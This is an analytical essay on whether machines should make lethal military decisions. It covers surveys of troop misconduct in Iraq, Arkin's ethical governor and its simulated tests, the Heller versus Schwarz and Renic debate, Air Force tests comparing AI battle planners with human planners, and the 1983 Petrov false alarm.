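The US Army sent several teams to Iraq to study its troops' mental health. The fourth, Mental Health Advisory Team IV (MHAT IV), was the first to ask about the treatment of civilians. It surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in August and September 2006, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, and also interviewed commanders and ran focus groups. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) later listed the soldiers' answers beside those from the 2007 survey. In the table, "rules of engagement" means a force's orders on when its members may shoot.

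| Soldiers who said that they... | 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | 2007 (2,195 soldiers) |
|---|---|---|
| had insulted or cursed civilians to their faces | 37% | 34% |
| had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% |
| had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6% | 6% |
| served with people who ignored the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% |
| would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian | 36% | 34% |
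| would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 44% | 41% |

Press reports from May 2007, when the Pentagon released the findings, do not match this table. Countercurrents said 55% of soldiers and 40% of Marines would report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent person. The Sun Journal said about 10% of all the troops had mistreated civilians or damaged property. Yet the 173 soldiers whom Warner and colleagues count for property damage make up almost 10% of the whole sample, before counting any Marines or soldiers who hit someone. Different handling of skipped questions can't easily explain both gaps, because the later figures are lower for reporting and higher for misconduct. The percentages are best read as approximate.

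The troops' attitudes were harsher than their conduct. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect, according to the U.S. Army's *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, and more than a third of each group would allow torture to save a comrade's life. JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) quotes the reply of Major General Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, that "they're not acting on those thoughts". That is a fair answer about torture, but it doesn't cover the soldiers who reported their own misconduct.

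According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, Pollock said that troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. Soldiers with heavy combat exposure, and those who met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), also reported high levels of misconduct. But Warner and colleagues point out that MHAT IV did not report a systematic analysis of these factors, so its figures can't show which of them mattered.

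### What the survey can and cannot support

Jelinek (2007), in *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*, reported for the Associated Press that officials chose the units that had seen the most combat. The rates therefore probably overstate misconduct among US troops in Iraq as a whole, though reluctance to confess, even anonymously, would lower them. The wording also let soldiers decide what counted as necessary, so a soldier who thought he had a good reason to kick a man could truthfully deny having done so "when it was not necessary".

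Causes are even harder to establish. An angry soldier may mistreat civilians because he is angry, or both the anger and the abuse may follow from an ambush the week before. Warner and colleagues tried to separate the factors in 421 soldiers from one brigade in 2008. Before adjustment, PTSD was associated with about four times the odds of having damaged property or hit a civilian unnecessarily. That association disappeared (odds ratio 1.00) after they adjusted for combat exposure and other factors. Each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat experiences was still associated with about 7% higher odds, so ten more points would roughly double them.

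Only 28 of the 421 soldiers had admitted such mistreatment, too few to separate several overlapping causes with much confidence. Combat exposure also combines several possible causes, because soldiers who fight more have more to fear and more friends to lose, but also spend more time among civilians and so have more chances to mistreat them.

The evidence supports Arkin's premise that people in heavy fighting commit abuses at a worrying rate, but it gives weaker support to the claim that acute stress is the cause. His remedy also fits these abuses poorly. MHAT IV mostly counted insults, blows and broken property, and a program that controls when a robot uses its weapons would prevent none of these unless the robot also replaced the soldier at the checkpoint or in the house search.

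### Arkin's case, and a cheaper remedy

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Arkin justifies building ethical rules into armed robots and presents a design for doing so. He had told the New York Times in 2008 of his hypothesis that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". A robot doesn't need to preserve itself, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is doubtful, even at the risk of being destroyed. It feels no anger over a dead comrade. It could also record and report abuses by the people around it, which matters if many soldiers would stay silent about a killing.

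Many of the benefits claimed for such robots don't require a machine that decides when to fire. A remotely controlled vehicle also keeps its operator out of danger, and a camera can record abuses without being mounted on an armed robot. But a remote operator can still be angry, tired or overloaded. The case for taking the person out of the decision therefore depends mostly on how much harm those states cause, and on whether something less drastic would reduce it.

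The armed forces responded to MHAT IV with training. In 2007 the Army said in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* that it had put more battlefield ethics into its courses for junior leaders. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, covered strategies for improving that training. The programme that Warner and colleagues assessed took 60 to 90 minutes. Officers at each level of command showed those directly below them short clips from war films such as *Platoon*, then led a discussion of what soldiers should do in similar situations.

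Before the training, 13.6% of the 397 soldiers surveyed in the brigade reported unnecessary damage to property. A few months after it, 5.0% of the 421 surveyed did. The share who said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian rose from 41.6% to 64.4%. Reports of hitting or kicking civilians fell from 6.1% to 3.3%, a change that could be due to chance.

The survey had no untrained comparison group, and the soldiers had recently heard from their leaders which answers were right, so some of the improvement may reflect only what they were willing to report. However, the later group had seen somewhat more combat, and troops who had been in Iraq longer generally reported worse conduct, so reports of misconduct would probably have risen without the training. A short course may well have prevented more of the abuses in the survey than any armed robot of the time could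 have.

### How the ethical governor works

The central part of Arkin's design is a program that reviews proposed attacks. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe limits. The program sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out. It can block an attack or change how the robot carries it out, but it never proposes one.

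Engineers write the rules as short logical statements. Prohibitions on attacking come from the law of war or the mission's rules of engagement, and obligations to attack come from the rules of engagement. The robot stores the law-of-war rules in a long-term memory that nobody can change without two-key permission, and the rules of engagement in a short-term memory.

When the robot proposes to fire, the check runs in this order:

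1. The perception software labels the target, for example as a combatant, and attaches a level of certainty. If the certainty falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot does not fire, though it may move to get a better view.
2. The governor turns sensor data, maps and mission details into statements such as "the target is inside the kill zone", meaning the area where the mission allows attacks.
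3. It tests every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the attack and reports which one.
4. It tests the obligations. If none applies, the robot does not fire, even though nothing forbids it.
5. It looks for a weapon and a release position that keep the expected civilian harm within a limit.

The whole test fits on one line. With λ for the certainty, τ for the threshold, *D* for the expected civilian harm and *L*(*m*) for the harm allowed against a target of military importance *m*, the robot may fire only if

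λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and *D* ≤ *L*(*m*)

The obligation test makes the robot more restrained than the law requires. The law of war generally permits attacks on enemy soldiers but does not require them, whereas this robot holds fire unless it is ordered to attack.

The limit *L*(*m*) comes from a table. A target of importance 1 justifies no civilian harm, importance 2 justifies low harm, importance 3 or 4 medium harm, and importance 5 high harm. Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical.

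### A convoy beside a hospital

One of their simulated tests shows what the governor can do and what it must get from other sources. An uncrewed aircraft finds a small enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The software that suggests actions always proposes an attack, so whether the aircraft attacks depends on the governor.

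| What the governor needs to know | Value in the test | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Whether this is an enemy convoy | Yes, with enough certainty | Perception software, which the designers assume to be accurate |
| How much certainty is enough | A fixed threshold | People, before the mission |
| Whether attacks are allowed here | The convoy is inside a kill zone | Mission orders |
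| Whether an attack is required | Enemy convoys must be attacked | Mission orders |
| What is nearby | Hospital, apartments, taxi | Maps and perception software |
| How important the target is | 2 out of 5 | People, before the mission |
| How far each weapon does harm | For a 500-pound bomb, 2,000 feet for civilians and 500 feet for buildings | Figures invented for the test |

The governor finds one applicable obligation and no applicable prohibitions. It then selects the bomb, which has a 90% chance of stopping the convoy, and tries different release positions until it finds one that spares both the hospital and the apartment building. The people in the taxi might still die, but a target of importance 2 justifies low civilian harm, so the governor permits the attack.

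In the same test, a Hellfire missile might have spared the taxi because it harms civilians only within 20 feet, though its chance of stopping the convoy is 20%. A commander who took the duty of precautions seriously would at least weigh the smaller weapon against the larger one. The governor's search never makes that comparison because it starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable result. This flaw would be easy to fix once someone noticed it.

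The program also applies judgments that people wrote into its rules. In the other published test, the aircraft finds enemy troops at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark and the rule forbids attacks near one. Closeness to the hospital does not block the attack on the convoy, but it rules out bomb positions that would damage the building. Whoever wrote the rules decided to treat the two sites differently, and nothing in the program can show whether that was wise.

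The hardest input to get right is the label "enemy convoy". Suppose the trucks are taking wounded soldiers to the hospital. A person might guess this from the trucks' slow speed and where they are heading, and then look for stretchers. This inference is abduction, and it has to happen before the governor starts. The governor has a rule for wounded enemies, but it can use the rule only if other software has already reported that they are wounded. If that software reports an ordinary convoy, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still approve an unlawful attack. The Vincennes crew's false "F-14" label would have caused the same error.

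Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate identification of targets is "a major assumption", and they had not yet settled how the governor would combine evidence from several sources. They automated only the part of a legal decision that follows once the facts are known. That part is worth automating because the governor would still apply rules that a frightened soldier might forget or ignore.

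They ran these tests in a simulator, and no field test of the governor seems to have been published. Communications of the ACM reports that a three-year, $300,000 grant from the US Army Research Office paid for Arkin's opinion survey, the design and a proof of concept. It adds that nobody knew when, "if ever", the Pentagon would use the system.

Because the governor only reviews proposals, it could also review a person's as easily as a robot's, and block an attack on a hospital that an exhausted crew had failed to recognise. The person would still interpret the situation, and the program would check the proposal against the rules, unaffected by fear. But a wrong refusal could leave troops defenceless, and automation bias could lead a crew to assume that an attack is lawful because the program hasn't blocked it.

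### Whether a machine could comply with the law

Critics of armed robots have focused on the inputs the governor lacks. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, argued that where fighters wear no uniform, troops must understand people's intentions to know whom they may attack, and that machines lack this understanding. In 2012, Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened mother running after her two children and yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, whereas a robot might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

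The philosopher Peter Asaro argued that proportionality is a problem for machines because lives and military aims have no fixed values that a program could look up. In his view, people partly set those values while judging whether an attack is proportionate.

In the 2023 law-journal article *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller quotes all of these objections and replies that the law depends much less on judging what people are thinking than the critics suppose. An enemy in uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking. A soldier surrenders by doing something recognisable, such as raising his hands or waving a white flag. A civilian who shoots at troops or carries ammunition to the front line loses protection because of the act, and only while taking part. Heller treats many of these as problems of recognising objects and behaviour, which machines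 may come to do as well as people.

Heller then works through Human Rights Watch's example of the mother and her children. If the guns are visibly toys, the robot has to recognise an object. If they look real but she is shouting at the children to put their toys down, it has to recognise speech, which it might do better than a soldier who doesn't know her language. Heller concedes that if the guns look real and she shouts nothing so clear, a person would be better at seeing that the children are playing. The example therefore still counts against autonomous weapons in this last case, but it covers fewer situations than Human Rights Watch suggested.

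Heller's reply to Asaro is less convincing. He accepts that machines will struggle to judge the military advantage of an attack, but argues that people are no better at applying such a vague standard. He adds that the problem hardly arises in missile defence or against a submarine at sea, and that precise weapons reduce civilian harm. But people can fire the same precise weapons, and precision does not prevent an attack on the wrong building, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy showed.

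The governor's table of limits suggests a narrower answer to Asaro, which is that people can make the value judgment in advance and leave the program to apply it, although they then make it without knowing about the taxi. More recently, researchers have asked large language models questions about targeting law. These models do not depend on such a table.

### Real soldiers and imagined machines

Heller's main objection is that critics compare the machine with an idealised soldier. He asks them to picture a recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, has recently lost a close friend and meets two fifteen-year-olds with realistic guns during a battle. That recruit may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or shoot before thinking.

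The research he cites makes this plausible. In one study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people nobody had positively identified as combatants. In another, anxious police officers made nearly twice as many wrong decisions about whether to shoot as calmer ones, and they shot almost one in five surrendering suspects. Infantry on a realistic course fired at more targets, including friendly ones, under high stress. These findings conflict with the laboratory result that stress helps people hold back an automatic response, and they come from tasks much closer to combat.

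Sharkey proposed addressing human weakness by training soldiers better and supervising them more closely. Heller doubts that this would work, citing American and Canadian military reviews that concluded that biases in judgment are very hard to train away, especially when decisions are fast. Warner and colleagues' results don't contradict him, because a film clip and a talk with an officer may change what soldiers think is acceptable without making them better at telling a toy gun from a real one. Training therefore looks more promising for preventing deliberate abuse than for preventing mistaken identity.

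Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accept that soldiers are flawed but turn Heller's charge against him, arguing that he compares real soldiers with an imaginary machine. They trace his figure of 94.78% accuracy to a company's own material about a system that sorted photographs of consumer goods. His figure of nearly 95% certainty in recognising weapons comes from a promotional video for a product that screens for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

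Even if the 95% figure were accurate, most of the machine's alarms could be false. Suppose that 2,000 people pass a checkpoint, 20 of them are armed, and the machine correctly classifies 95% of the armed people and 95% of the unarmed ones. It would flag 19 armed people and 99 unarmed ones. These false alarms are a reason to distrust the machine with a weapon, but they don't show that a person would be a better choice, because people with the error rate of those anxious police officers would do worse.

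Schwarz and Renic also point to distribution shift. Bad weather, odd camera angles and a shortage of violent footage for training all make human actions harder for software to recognise, and an enemy will add camouflage. Schwarz and Renic acknowledge that more data and better hardware may reduce some of these problems, but they call the belief that autonomous weapons will one day outperform people morally "an article of faith".

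They are less persuasive when they deny that critics idealise soldiers, writing that no critic relies on people in war being mostly good. But Heller's complaint was largely about perception, and he quotes the philosopher Robert Sparrow crediting people with a powerful, highly developed ability to read one another's intentions. That claim needs to be tested on tired people under fire, as much as claims about the machine's accuracy need to be tested.

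Each side has strong evidence about only one half of the comparison between soldiers and machines. Heller's studies raise the estimate of the human error rate, while Schwarz and Renic give reasons to expect that machines will often err in unfamiliar cases and that such cases will be common. None of the studies described here tests soldiers and a machine in the same ambiguous encounters, so Heller's prediction that machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers remains unproven, and so does the claim that they never could.

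### Whether a machine should kill even if it complied

Some critics would object to the robot even if it passed that test. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to use force, "even if it may be more accurate than humans". In his view, a person should make a fresh decision each time. His objection differs in kind from those of Sharkey and Human Rights Watch, although campaigners often make both kinds at once.

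Heller replies that the people who chose the targeting rules made the decision to kill, and the machine only carries out those rules. He compares this with "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area where enemies may be hiding without knowing whom they will hit. Schwarz and Renic answer that those soldiers still understand what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it as they fire. They argue that someone who wrote a rule months earlier has not made the same decision, particularly since Heller accepts that nobody can know in advance every target the weapon will attack.

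Schwarz and Renic draw a real distinction here, but how much weight it deserves is open to question. Heller objects that a ban based on the dignity of human decisions would apply even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, in which case upholding the principle would mean more civilian deaths. Schwarz and Renic mostly respond that nobody can weigh the harms and benefits so neatly, and that the machines will not perform as he hopes. That may be right, but it returns the argument to what machines can do. Someone whose moral objection does not depend on how the machines perform still has to say how many additional deaths they would accept to uphold it.

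Arkin's design partly meets the objection. The governor's procedure runs only while somebody has authorised lethal force and taken responsibility for it, so a person is answerable for the mission from the start. That person accepts in advance that an attack on a target of importance 2 may kill a few civilians, and does not decide again when the aircraft finds the taxi.

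## Air Force tests of AI against human battle planners

In 2025 the US Air Force gave human planners and software the same planning problems and compared their answers. It called the experiments the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The results partly answer the comparison objection, but they cover only one kind of military work and the evidence has large gaps.

Information overload was part of the reason for the experiments. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind them, said the armed forces were getting better at moving data to decision-makers, and he wondered whether people would reach a limit beyond which machines had to absorb some of it (Osborn, 2026, *Air Force AI shortens targeting attack from 10 minutes to 10 seconds*).

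### What the planners had to decide

A battle manager matches aircraft, weapons and sensors to tasks during an operation. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) quotes one battle manager, Captain Steven Mohan, on why this takes time. A single order might need weapons on two aircraft, an intelligence aircraft to support them and a data link. Weather and the risk to civilians also affect the choice, and several orders can arrive at once.

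The Air Force divides command into about 50 decisions, and each round of DASH in 2025 tested software for one of them. MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, later combined three of these decisions.

| Round | What the software had to produce | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Actions that are possible, permitted and desirable, from attack to rescue | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Errors "on par" with people |
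| DASH-2, July 2025 | The best available weapon for a target already identified | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy "on par" with people |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | A full course of action, with routes, timing and supporting forces | Up to 90% faster than people, who took about 19 minutes | Best software 97% viable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three in sequence | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure |

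American and Canadian battle managers took part in the first round, DASH-1, and British battle managers joined them for the third. Four companies wrote software for DASH-1 and six for each of the later rounds in 2025, alongside a team of Air Force programmers. The Air Force has not named the companies.

Each round lasted about two weeks. Developers watched the battle managers work without help, wrote a tool, tried it in a simulation and revised it, often sitting beside the people who would use it. In DASH-2 the practice simulations ran for 45 minutes. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that DASH-1 measured the benefit by having battle managers handle a scenario unaided, then similar scenarios with the software. They had therefore practised before they used the software, which may account for some of the improvement.

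### What the Air Force reported

The Department of War's official summary of the second round, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), states that the software generated 30 times more options than teams of people alone. Other accounts are hard to reconcile with this. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on Ohlund's team, said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. By his figures, the software was 120 times faster, or 400 times faster per plan, but produced only about three times as many plans. The software was clearly much faster, but no single ratio is very reliable. The officers may have been describing different tasks or tools.

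In the third round, the problems included planning a long-range strike and moving aircraft to new bases. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, people took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The best software reached 97%, and Ohlund said the systems could generate plans in under a minute.

If those percentages are a fair measure, more than half of the plans that trained people proposed would not have worked, while software written in two weeks almost never proposed an unworkable plan.

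### The wrong weapon for the weather

Two months after DASH-2, Claude gave reporters a more cautious account than the official one. The machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", he said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example, a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Infrared sensors find targets by their heat, which thick cloud can block.

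Claude did not give an error rate. His warning is compatible with the finding that the software was as accurate as people, because people also produce plans that fail. Software that matches their accuracy can still need checking.

Breaking Defense adds that subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct. Anyone would reject a plan to send tanks on an air mission, but the infrared plan might name a real weapon, an aircraft that can carry it and the correct target. Its flaw is that it leaves out the weather's effect on the weapon. To notice this, a checker has to know how the weapon finds its target, know the weather at the time of the attack, and think to connect the two.

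Many participants did not know the weapons well. The DASH-2 simulations included Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber capabilities. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and that he liked the idea of software suggesting options he would not have thought of. But someone who would not have thought of an option is less likely to see a small mistake in it. The software therefore helps most where its users are least able to check it, and automation bias makes a careful check even less likely.

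Claude blamed the short schedule, which left no time to build in all the necessary checks. He expected later versions to make fewer errors, but thought a person would have to review the plans for the foreseeable future.

DASH-3 did little to show whether developers had fixed the weather problem. Its simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff announced events by hand, such as a closed airfield or a delay. A closed airfield changes where an aircraft can land, but it doesn't test whether software accounts for cloud blinding a sensor, so a tool could have scored 97% in DASH-3 and still made Claude's mistake. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the tests, describes weather as a key focus of the round. Ohlund said that it was not a primary focus.

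### Whether 97% against 48% is a fair comparison

The Air Force compared its best software with the average result for people. It has not published scores for the other six teams' tools or for the best human planner. A force may reasonably care most about the best tool because it can buy that one, but it can also choose its planners. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best planner, or the average tool with the average planner.

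The Air Force has also not said how many people took part in DASH-3 or how many plans it scored. If evaluators marked each plan as valid or not and rounded the percentages to whole numbers, the smallest possible samples are 29 plans for the 97% figure (28 valid) and 21 plans for the 48% figure (10 valid). Even with samples that small, chance would produce such a large gap less than once in 1,000 tries, after allowing for the selection of the best of seven tools. But this assumes that each plan was an independent attempt. If three people wrote most of the human plans and one of them misunderstood jamming, that mistake could have made many plans invalid.

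A bigger difficulty is that the problems were unfamiliar to the people. Ohlund explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately took operators outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems that involved several services. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The 48% therefore doesn't measure how often battle managers get their ordinary work right.

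The problems were new to both the people and the software, and both received the same briefing of about 20 pages. It ranged from the commander's general aims to spreadsheets of the chances that a given missile or jammer would defeat a given target. According to Ohlund, however, developers at the company behind the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form the software could use. The developers had thus done part of the work of understanding the problem before the clock started, while the human planners had to do it under pressure.

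A useful third group would have been planners who received the same cleaned data in searchable form. Breaking Defense reports that people often became overwhelmed by the new information and forgot or misremembered it. Ohlund said, "The computer does not forget." But an ordinary reference table would also have preserved the information, and if a good one had raised the planners from 48% to 80%, much of the advantage would have come from better access to facts.

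Scoring is another weak point. The Air Force designed the problems, ran the experiment and judged the answers. In its public accounts, it does not define "viable" or "tactically valid", or say whether the judges knew which plans came from software. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told DVIDS that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. She may have used a weaker tool than the one that scored 97%, or a plan may have counted as viable even though it still needed work.

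The problems also suited software in a way that real operations may not. The briefing listed the available weapons and the odds of success, so much of the task was looking up facts and combining them without forgetting any. One DASH-3 problem involved an unexplained electromagnetic signal, but the planners had to work out how to collect intelligence on it, not decide what it was. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about abduction, the skill that critics think machines lack.

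Despite these reservations, DASH-3 is reasonable evidence that good software can beat people at assembling a plan from many documented facts in a hurry. Planning staffs do a lot of this work. It would be a mistake to apply the same percentages to identifying an aircraft or judging whether a convoy is carrying wounded soldiers.

Breaking Defense also reports that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, according to Ohlund, and that generating courses of action was only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces could carry out.

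### Whether stress caused the human errors

The organisers of DASH-3 wanted the operators under stress, and Ohlund said they made the scenarios urgent so that people had to decide at once. There was no calmer group for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of the human errors stress caused. The unfamiliar weapons, the 20 pages of reading and the substitute data could have led a relaxed planner to make poor plans too.

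The Air Force has collected data that might help. Researchers from its 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people work with technology, recorded operators' workload in DASH-2. A photograph in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows specialists analysing workload data during another round in July 2026. But the Air Force does not seem to have released the workload figures or a technical report for any round.

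A tool that lets people produce equally good plans with less effort might help them stay accurate through a long night of work. It might also make them less attentive, as Kahneman and Klein warned about people who supervise algorithms.

Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the experiments, told the Dayton Daily News that people and machines together will outperform either working alone. Supporting that claim requires scores for people alone, software alone, and people using the software. The Air Force has published only the first two for DASH-3. The best tool is right 97% of the time, so a person reviewing its plans could raise accuracy by at most three percentage points by catching the wrong ones. The reviewer might also reject good plans or introduce new mistakes, which could lower accuracy by much more.

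### Six thousand options

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options in an hour for about 20 problems, which is roughly 300 per problem. One company's recommendations were about 70% valid, and the Air Force said that a single change to its algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. It did not say whether this company was one of the two that produced 6,000 options. Putting the figures together still gives an idea of how much checking such tools could create:

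6,000 × (1 − 0.70) = 1,800 invalid options

6,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 600 invalid options

Improving the software removes 1,200 bad options but does not shorten the check, because nobody knows beforehand which options are bad. At one minute each, checking all 6,000 takes 100 hours. A minute may also be too short to notice that a weapon's sensor does not work through cloud.

The volume also means that software with an error rate "on par" with people's would leave many more bad options to find. People who produced one thirtieth as many options would have about 200. If 70% of those were valid, 60 would be bad, compared with 1,800 of the software's at the same error rate.

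The tools ranked their options, so a crew doesn't need to read 300 ways of attacking one target. Senior Airman Besner Carranza told DefenseScoop that battle managers chose from the ranked list, which often came with the software's reasoning. If a crew reads only the top three options for each of the 20 problems, it has 60 to check, which takes one hour at the same pace instead of 100. But the crew then depends on the ranking to put valid options at the top.

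Ohlund said that the software ranked options by the commander's intent and the changing situation. An option can match that intent and still be impossible. If a commander wanted a radar destroyed quickly without risk to pilots, the software might rank a fast, long-range attack first even though its sensor would not work that day. If the ranking took no account of validity and 70% of options were valid, about 18 of the 60 options on the shortlists would be bad. If the errors were also unrelated, about two shortlists in three would contain at least one bad option (1 − 0.7³ is 0.66), and all three options would be bad in only about 3% of cases.

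The errors were probably related. If one change would have cut a company's invalid share from about 30% to less than 10%, at least two thirds of its invalid recommendations had the same cause. For example, software might have 300 options for attacking a target under cloud, 90 with an infrared weapon that doesn't work in cloud and 210 with a radar-guided one that does. Because the software doesn't account for the weather, it gives the infrared weapon a 90% chance of hitting and the radar-guided one 80%. If it ranks the options by those chances, all 90 invalid options come above all 210 valid ones. A crew that reads the top three sees three invalid plans, and may be reassured because they agree.

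Errors that share a cause are also easier to remove once somebody finds that cause. An officer who remembers the cloud can reject all 90 infrared options at once, and a developer can add a rule that prevents them. A crew that understands the fault therefore needs far less than 100 hours for the work. If the crew doesn't understand it, the one-hour shortlist offers much less protection than it seems to.

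To rank plans safely, the software therefore has to remove impossible options before ordering the rest, using current information about weather, fuel and the state of each weapon. It also has to put different kinds of plan near the top, so that one false assumption cannot invalidate the whole shortlist. If it lacks a fact, such as the cloud cover over the target, it should flag the gap, because a score alone would hide it. The best measure of all this would be the share of valid plans among the first few a crew sees, but the Air Force has not reported that share for DASH-2.

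Ranking also affects who makes the decision. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that he uses "human on the loop" to mean that the computer makes and prioritises all the recommendations and a person makes some final decisions. By the more common definition, that person is still in the loop, because nothing happens without their approval. But they choose from a few plans that the software has selected from hundreds, and may never see the best one.

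### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026, MASH made ranking more important by feeding each tool's output into the next. According to Henley (2026) in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, the first tool recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the weapons or other capabilities that could achieve each action, and the third took the matches in order of rank and added the supporting forces each would need. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that the three tools in each simulation came from different teams.

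In a sequence like this, small error rates compound. If each of three tools were right 97% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right in 91% of cases (0.97³). If each were right 90% of the time, the figure would fall to 73%. A finished plan takes 13 steps, and if each were done correctly 97% of the time, only 67% of plans would be free of error unless someone corrected mistakes along the way.

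Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the software it completed five or six in that time. Some of the gain may have come from a week's practice. The crew used the time saved to do more tasks, which left about ten minutes for each, including any check of the software's work. After DASH-2, Ohlund had also welcomed the prospect of carrying out several kill chains at once.

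The Air Force has published even less about the accuracy of MASH than about DASH-3. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed much faster decisions. Henley reports that the number and quality of plans rose in the second week but gives no percentages. *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?*, published by the Turkish outlet Ekonomim, gives the number of personnel as about 100 but doesn't say how many were planners.

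The Air Force ran another DASH in July 2026, with a Space Force officer or enlisted member leading a mixed crew. The hosts' veteran operators wrote the scenarios, which changed the rules of engagement while the crew was working, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Frost said the round showed that a well-designed team of people and software can free up an operator's mental resources, but the article gives no measurements.

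Ohlund said that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems could test the critics' claim about interpretation much better than a spreadsheet of missiles does. They will also be harder to score, because experienced officers may disagree about which plan is sound. The results would be easier to believe if outside judges scored the plans without knowing whether a person or a machine had written each one.

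## False alarms from warning and missile systems in 1983 and 2003

In the Air Force's planning experiments, the worst result of a bad plan was a low score. In two older cases, people had minutes or less to judge a machine's warning of incoming missiles, and a wrong answer could kill. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a false warning from satellites. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American missile crews twice acted on false warnings and killed two British airmen and an American pilot.

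### An alarm for five missiles

Oko was a Soviet satellite system that watched for missile launches from the United States. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs what happened at Oko's command centre outside Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. A computer that analysed the satellite data reported a launch and, a few minutes later, several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". RFE/RL gives the total as five missiles. Relations with the United States were already tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing 269 people.

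The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was frightened. In WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), he recalls that all he had to do was reach for the phone to his commanders, but he couldn't move and felt he was "sitting on a hot frying pan". According to Russia Matters, he had ten minutes to make the call. His crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but he still reported that the alarm was false.

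He had several reasons:

- A real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, since its purpose would be to cripple the Soviet Union before it could respond.
- An attack without any preceding crisis was unlikely, even in that tense autumn.
- Oko had entered service only nine months earlier, and false alarms were known to happen.
- The operators could look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch.
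- Ground radar showed nothing unusual.

The radar evidence was probably weaker at the time than it looks now. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the radars would have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites. During those minutes, the radar screens would have been empty whether or not an attack was under way.

The picture was more useful because it did not pass through the algorithm that classified the signal, although it could not have exposed a faulty sensor, since it came from the same satellite as the alarm. An official commission later blamed the algorithm for mishandling the signal in difficult lighting. Petrov was also unusually well placed to suspect the software, because his regular job was to fine-tune it.

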